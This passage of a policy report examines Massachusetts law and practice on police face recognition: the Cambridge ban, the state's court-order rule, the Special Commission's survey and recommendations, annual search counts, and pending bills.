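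Brooks added that prosecutors never introduce a tip in court. This can put defendants at a disadvantage. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the commission that defendants need to know which algorithm and settings the police used and whether the search returned other candidates. If the software ranked another man above Jones, for example, Jones's lawyer would want to ask whether detectives had investigated that man.

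The Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents big-city police chiefs, proposed accuracy standards as "the soundest alternative" to a ban. Police would use only well-trained algorithms that met accuracy thresholds, and governments would pay for independent testing. The Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association added that human eyewitnesses are also prone to error and bias, and that software is easier to test and audit. The comparison is fair because banning face recognition does not stop detectives from relying on eyewitnesses. But a search usually adds the software's errors to those of the reviewer and the witness. Accuracy standards would help most if they covered poor surveillance images and the people who review the results, but they would not prevent the tracking of protesters.

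The police also argued that a ban harms victims. Several agencies told the Special Commission that face recognition had identified suspects they would not have found otherwise. The Suffolk County District Attorney's Office said the benefits are greatest in counterterrorism, transportation security, and investigations of missing and exploited children. The clearest examples are in child protection. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children uses a tool with face recognition to identify victims of sex trafficking, and police in New Delhi used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children. These cases show that face recognition can be valuable, but counts of identifications and arrests do not show how many cases investigators would have solved by other means. It is also unclear how many serious cases in Cambridge, if any, the ban has made harder to solve.

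Digital Fourth, an advocacy group that worked for the bans in Cambridge, Somerville, Brookline and Boston, told the commission that none of those communities had "faced crime waves as a result". It suggested that avoiding face recognition might even help the police by sparing them false leads. The group offered no comparison with similar cities. Crime rates are also a poor measure of a ban's effect, because detectives mainly use face recognition to identify a suspect after a crime. A ban would more likely affect the share of crimes they solve. The pandemic also disrupted crime and policing soon after Cambridge adopted its ban.

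Even the share of crimes solved might not reveal the effect. Suppose police in a city solve 400 of 1,000 serious crimes in a year, and face recognition would have helped them solve five more. The share would rise from 40% to 40.5%, a change too small to separate from ordinary variation between years. A better study would compare individual investigations in which police had an image of an unknown suspect, in similar cities with and without bans. Researchers could count how many of these cases the police solved, how long they took, and how many innocent people they questioned or arrested. Without such evidence, claims that bans are harmless or that they protect criminals are not well supported.

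### Reasons for a moratorium and reasons for a ban

McGovern wanted to wait for proof that surveillance was safe. A moratorium would have allowed for that, since better software and stricter procedures might one day provide the proof. The council would first have to decide what counts as safe. For example, it could set a maximum false positive rate for every demographic group on images from ordinary security cameras, and require independent evidence before any arrest. GBH's report of the speech mentions no such test.

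Concern about tracking supports a permanent ban, because tracking becomes more effective as the software improves. But a council could ban tracking and still let detectives use a single image to search for a suspect. Crockford made a similar distinction in 2019, telling GBH that the ACLU wanted a permanent ban only on tracking people in public, and a moratorium on other government use. Crockford also acknowledged that face recognition could be useful to the police.

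Cambridge banned the use of face recognition both to track people's movements and to identify someone from an image. A permanent ban is harder to justify when police are searching for a burglar caught on camera, because the search produces possible names and not a history of anyone's movements. The best argument for banning such searches too is what happened in Baltimore, since police who can identify a burglar from a still can identify a protester from a news photograph in the same way. Supporters of regulation believe that a judge or a strict rule can allow the search for the burglar and prevent the search for the protester, while supporters of a ban doubt that such limits will work.

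## State law, the Special Commission and the Cambridge ban

Since July 2021, police in Massachusetts have generally needed a court order for a face recognition search. The rule comes from a police reform law, chapter 253 of the Acts of 2020, which Governor Charlie Baker signed on 31 December 2020, almost a year after the Cambridge vote. Cambridge police have to obey both the state law and the city's ban. Most other police in the state need to follow only the court-order rule, so state records give some idea of how regulated use works.

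### The bill that Baker refused to sign

The legislature first passed a stricter bill. According to Biometric Update's *Massachusetts partially bans police facial recognition use in latest reform bill*, it barred police departments and other public agencies from using face recognition, but let police search the driver's license database with a warrant, or without one if someone was in immediate danger. Baker sent the bill back and asked legislators to remove these rules, writing that the rules ignored the technology's important role.

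CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news outlet, described the law that Baker then signed as a compromise. The law put some limits on police searches and created a commission to study further limits. The ACLU of Massachusetts called its wording "much weaker". One large change was that the limits now applied only to police. For example, state law does not stop a city's parking office from using face recognition, but the Cambridge ban does.

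### How the court-order rule works

The Massachusetts legislature's *Section 220* requires a police department that wants a face recognition search to send a written request to the Registry of Motor Vehicles, the State Police or the FBI. In most cases the department also needs a court order, which requires specific facts giving "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information would be relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation, or would reduce a substantial risk of harm. The investigation can concern any crime, however minor.

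A detective with a clear picture of a burglar at work could probably meet this standard and get a probable-cause warrant too. The two standards differ more when the picture shows people who may have done nothing wrong. Suppose someone breaks a window at a protest, and a photograph shows ten people standing nearby. A court might let the police identify all ten, because the names of witnesses are relevant to the investigation. The warrant that the Special Commission later proposed would require probable cause to believe that the person the police wanted to identify had committed a felony. The court-order rule therefore protects protesters less than the warrant would, and protesters were one of the Cambridge sponsors' main concerns.

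Police do not need an order to identify a dead person, or when they reasonably believe that an emergency involving a substantial risk of harm requires an immediate search. An emergency request must be narrow, and police must record the facts supporting it.

The law defines a search as an attempt to identify an unknown person by comparing an image with a set of images of known people, and that set cannot include video. Tracking a known person through recordings from many cameras does not fit this definition, so the law does not appear to require an order for it. The first court-ordered request after the law took effect did not count as a search because the police already knew who was in the picture, according to the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Searches*.

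A separate clause lets police accept a match from a shop or another outside party, unless a public official knowingly solicited it in violation of the state's procedure.

The state law also covers hospital and university police, including those at Harvard and MIT, to whom the city's ban does not apply. A Harvard officer with a court order could therefore request a face recognition search that the ban prevents Cambridge police from requesting.

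Section 220 does not require prosecutors to tell defendants about a search. It also does not exclude the results of an unlawful search from court or give the person concerned a right to sue.

### The Registry's own searches

The state uses face recognition far more often to check for driver's license fraud than to investigate other crimes. In 2021 the Registry told the Special Commission that it ran nearly 6,000 images a day through its software. The software compares a new photograph with earlier ones of the same customer, then with the whole gallery of nearly six million images, to find people who hold licenses in more than one name.

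The software flagged between 1,200 and 1,500 images a day for staff to review. Some commissioners saw the number of flags as a sign that the software was inaccurate, but the number also depends on the match threshold, and an agency looking for fraud may prefer a low one. Staff passed only about 50 cases a day to the State Police, so a flag is weak evidence of fraud until someone has checked it.

The court-order rule does not apply to the State Police when they investigate the Registry's documents. Nearly everyone with a Massachusetts license is therefore in a gallery that the state searches every day without a court order, and a city ban cannot change that.

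### The Special Commission and its survey

The 2020 law gave the commission 22 seats. Kimberly Budd, the chief justice of the state's highest court, declined a seat because judicial ethics rules barred her from serving or naming a substitute, which left 21 members. Kade Crockford held the seat reserved for the ACLU of Massachusetts. Other members included Senator Cynthia Creem and Representative David Rogers, who had sponsored the 2019 moratorium bills, and representatives of the State Police, the Registry, and the associations of police chiefs and district attorneys. The commission met eight times between April and December 2021, and Crockford briefed it on the local bans in July.

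That August the commission sent a survey to 357 local police agencies, 11 district attorneys' offices, the State Police and the Registry. It received 167 responses and tallied 166, because the Registry answered separately in writing. Of those, 131 agencies neither used face recognition nor planned to. Twelve planned to start, 11 had used or tested it and stopped, nine were using it, and three did not answer the question. The commission reported the 131 agencies as 80.4% of 166, but that percentage is correct only for the 163 that answered the question.

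More than half of the local agencies the commission contacted, about 200, never replied. If departments that used the technology were less willing to discuss it, the survey understates its use. The commission nevertheless relied on the survey to argue that tighter limits would not "unduly burden criminal investigations". The figures support the narrower conclusion that most of the responding agencies would notice no change, but they don't show how much the other agencies would lose.

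A second survey went to the 20 agencies that reported past or current use, and 14 replied. They named several private systems, including Clearview AI, although most had used the state's fusion center. Apart from the State Police, none had standards or guidelines for using face recognition. Most relied on whoever ran the search to judge the quality of the image and the accuracy of the match. The commission called this "alarming and problematic".

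### The recommendations of March 2022

A majority of the commission concluded that police should be able to use face recognition under tight limits. The biggest change among its 13 recommendations was to replace the court-order rule with a probable-cause warrant requirement and allow searches only in felony investigations. Police could still search without a warrant to identify a dead person, or in an emergency involving immediate danger of death or serious injury. For emergency searches, the department would have to send a court a sworn explanation within 48 hours.

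Only the State Police would run searches or ask the FBI to run them. Police could not use the technology to track people or infer their emotions, though they could still search with an image from a security video. Prosecutors would have to tell defendants if face recognition had identified them, and courts and agencies could not consider information that police had obtained unlawfully.

Several commissioners and advocacy groups wanted to let people sue over violations, as Maine's 2021 law does, but the commission did not recommend it. The legislature had told the commission to recommend regular, independent bias testing for the Registry's system. None of the 13 recommendations does so, although one would require a public hearing before the State Police could adopt new software. Leaving out bias testing is a serious omission because error rates differ so much between products and demographic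 groups. The commission also put off recommendations on schools and other agencies outside law enforcement.

Fifteen members voted for the report, four voted against it and two abstained. The supporters included Crockford and Major Mark Cyr, who represented the State Police. The registrar and the public safety secretary's representative abstained.

The opponents were William Brooks and Edward Conley, the police chiefs of Norwood and Gloucester; Michael O'Keefe, the district attorney for Cape Cod and the Islands; and John Woodward, a professor. Brooks and O'Keefe argued that a match is only a lead, like an anonymous tip. Brooks also told CommonWealth Beacon that the felony limit would prevent searches for someone who steals a phone from a porch, and that even some assaults are misdemeanors. O'Keefe wrote that police "must be allowed to do their job", according to WBUR's *A state commission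 wants new limits on how police use facial recognition*. The reasons for Conley's and Woodward's votes are unclear. Speaking for the police chiefs' association, Conley had told the commission that "reasonable regulations" were acceptable.

Brooks called a warrant "overreaching" because police normally need one to enter places where people expect privacy, such as their homes. A thief on a shop's camera has little claim to privacy, but the search also covers the license photographs of millions of people who aren't suspects, any of whom could be falsely matched. Representative Michael Day, who co-chaired the commission, compared face recognition to wiretapping, which requires a warrant. That comparison fits continuous tracking better than a search with one image, which reveals a possible name but nothing the person said or did in private.

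The felony limit has a drawback, which Brooks's example describes fairly. How much the warrant would add to that drawback depends on the case. The Project on Government Oversight told the commission that probable cause should be easy to show when a photograph captures someone committing a crime. In such cases, the warrant would mean some extra work for the police. It would mainly prevent searches for people who are merely nearby.

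### How often police use face recognition

Crockford has said that police in Massachusetts have "basically stopped using the technology". The state's annual counts of searches allow a partial test of that claim. Every quarter, police agencies must report each search to the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security, which must publish the information by 1 September each year.

The Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* lists eight requests to the State Police in its 2022 edition, 14 in its 2023 edition and 45 in its 2024 edition. The last two editions each cover about 13 months, and both include the same two searches from September 2023. Sorting the entries into September-to-August years gives a fairer comparison.

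| Year beginning | Searches | With a court order | Without a court order | Searches with a potential match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| September 2022 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| September 2023 | 40 | 33 | 7 | 14 |

Crockford's description fits the first year well but the third year less well, because searches had risen fivefold to 40. That is still very few for a state with more than 350 local police agencies.

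It is also hard to say that police "stopped" using face recognition without knowing how often they used it before. The State Police used it in 2020 but did not record their searches in a way that allows a comparison. In the commission's survey, 18 agencies reported how many searches they had run, and the ranges they chose add up to at least 165. It is unclear what period those searches cover. Since 11 of the 18 agencies reported five or fewer, many departments may have rarely used face recognition in the first place.

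The counts cover requests to the State Police, so they probably miss some searches. They might not include a request that a local department sent directly to the FBI, and they would not include an officer's unlawful use of a private app. No published count for the period after September 2024 has been found. In June 2026, the only face recognition report listed on the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's public reports page was the 2023 report.

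Of the 37 court-ordered searches in the 2024 report, 25 were for theft, break-ins, fraud or forgery, two were for homicide and one was for rape. Several were listed as larceny of more than $1,200, a felony in Massachusetts. The commission's felony limit would still allow those searches if police could show probable cause, but it would probably have prevented one for shoplifting.

The 2024 report's summary mentions seven searches without a court order, but its list contains eight. Seven of the eight were attempts to identify dead people, and the other concerned a fraudulent license. The 2023 report records a Norwood request about identity fraud and larceny by check as an emergency, although the law requires a substantial risk of harm for an emergency request. The case may have involved a danger that the entry doesn't mention, or someone may have chosen the wrong category. The sworn statement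 to a court that the commission proposed would have made it easier to tell which.

The reports also do not show whether the potential match was the right person or whether police made an arrest. The law requires agencies to record individual characteristics included in each request, but the published entries show only that the agency submitted photographs. Nobody can use the entries to check whether searches or errors fall more heavily on one racial group.

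### The bills since the commission's report

In February 2021, before the commission first met, a legislator filed *An Act to regulate face surveillance* (Massachusetts General Court, 2021), a bill to replace section 220. Later bills followed the commission's recommendations. The Judiciary Committee endorsed one of them, H.4359, in February 2024 (Massachusetts General Court, *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission*, 2024). The bill then went to the House Ways and Means Committee, which reviews legislation that affects state finances. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, lists no action on it after that.

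Legislators tried again in the next session. Creem's Senate bill, S.1053, had a hearing in July 2025, and the Judiciary Committee reported it favorably on 29 September, according to the Massachusetts General Court. The committee also reported a House version, H.4640, favorably on 23 October. Both bills went to their chambers' Ways and Means committees. The General Court's records list S.1053 as still there in May 2026 and H.4640 as still there on 11 August.

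Whether either bill has moved since August is unconfirmed. *Beacon Hill Roll Call* (Katzen, 2026) reported no roll-call votes in either chamber in the week of 23 November. The session ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must start again.

Massachusetts bill H.4640, *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), goes beyond the commission's report in some places. It would give defendants the other possible matches from the search and the software's accuracy rate. It would require public agencies outside law enforcement to report their searches but would not otherwise restrict them.

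The bill would loosen the clause on unsolicited evidence. Police could not accept a match that an officer had unlawfully solicited, but the bill drops the current law's reference to other public officials. A school administrator could arguably ask a company to identify someone and then give the name to the police.

Police Magazine (2023), a trade publication, warned that an earlier version of the bill would delay results for weeks or months and make the technology "almost useless in criminal investigations". The state's counts give some reason to doubt this, because the State Police already ran the searches they cover, and requests increased while most needed a court order. But a warrant is harder to get than those orders, so the bill would probably prevent some searches that police can now make.

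### Whether state law overrides the Cambridge ban

Neither section 220 nor H.4640 contains a clause that overrides local bans. The current law provides that police "may" perform a search for the purposes it lists, so a department that never searches complies with it. Without such a clause, someone challenging the Cambridge ban would have to argue that the ban conflicts with the state law or defeats that law's purpose.

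That argument looks weak. Seven municipalities had already passed bans or other limits when Baker signed the law, and the legislature did not cancel them. The commission reviewed eight local measures and did not recommend overriding any of them. Even if the state wanted one consistent system for all police, as an opponent could argue, consistent rules for departments that search do not require every department to search. Whether a court has considered the question is unconfirmed.

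H.4640 would also prevent cities from being more permissive than the state. It would forbid police use of face recognition unless an act of the legislature (a "general or special law") authorized it. If Cambridge repealed its ban, its police would still need a warrant for most searches.

| Situation | Cambridge ban | State law now | H.4640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a suspect from a still | Forbidden | Court order, any crime | Probable-cause warrant, felonies only |
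| Emergency | No exception confirmed | Allowed if there is a substantial risk of harm | Allowed if there is immediate danger of death or serious injury |
| Identifying a dead person | No exception confirmed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tracking a known person through video | Forbidden | Apparently outside the court-order rule | Forbidden |
| Use by a city parking office | Forbidden | Not restricted | Allowed, but the office must report searches |

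The state's lists of requests from September 2021 to September 2024 do not name the police of Cambridge or of the other seven municipalities with local limits, although one entry gives an officer's name without a department. This is consistent with the bans working, but most departments without bans made no requests either.

The 2024 list includes "Simmons PD", presumably the police of Simmons University in Boston. That department obtained a potential match in a larceny case, although a city ban covers Boston's own police. Harvard and MIT police do not appear in the lists. State Police officers made at least 17 of the 45 requests in the 2024 report, and it is unclear whether any of their cases arose in Cambridge.

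The lists also allow a rough estimate of how many searches the ban has prevented. They contain 65 separate searches over about three years. Cambridge has around 118,000 of the state's seven million residents, so at the average state rate its police would have requested about one search. Norwood, with about 32,000 residents, made four requests, and at that rate Cambridge would have made about 15. Roughly a third of the 65 searches returned a potential match, so the ban may have prevented Cambridge police from getting anywhere from zero to about five leads, some of which could have pointed to the wrong person.

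The ban is hardest to defend when police want to identify someone who has died. A wrong match could distress a family, but it would not lead to a false arrest, and the search would not deter anyone from protesting. Three of the seven such searches in the 2024 report produced a potential match. If the Cambridge ordinance has no exception for these cases, the council could add one without letting police search for suspects.
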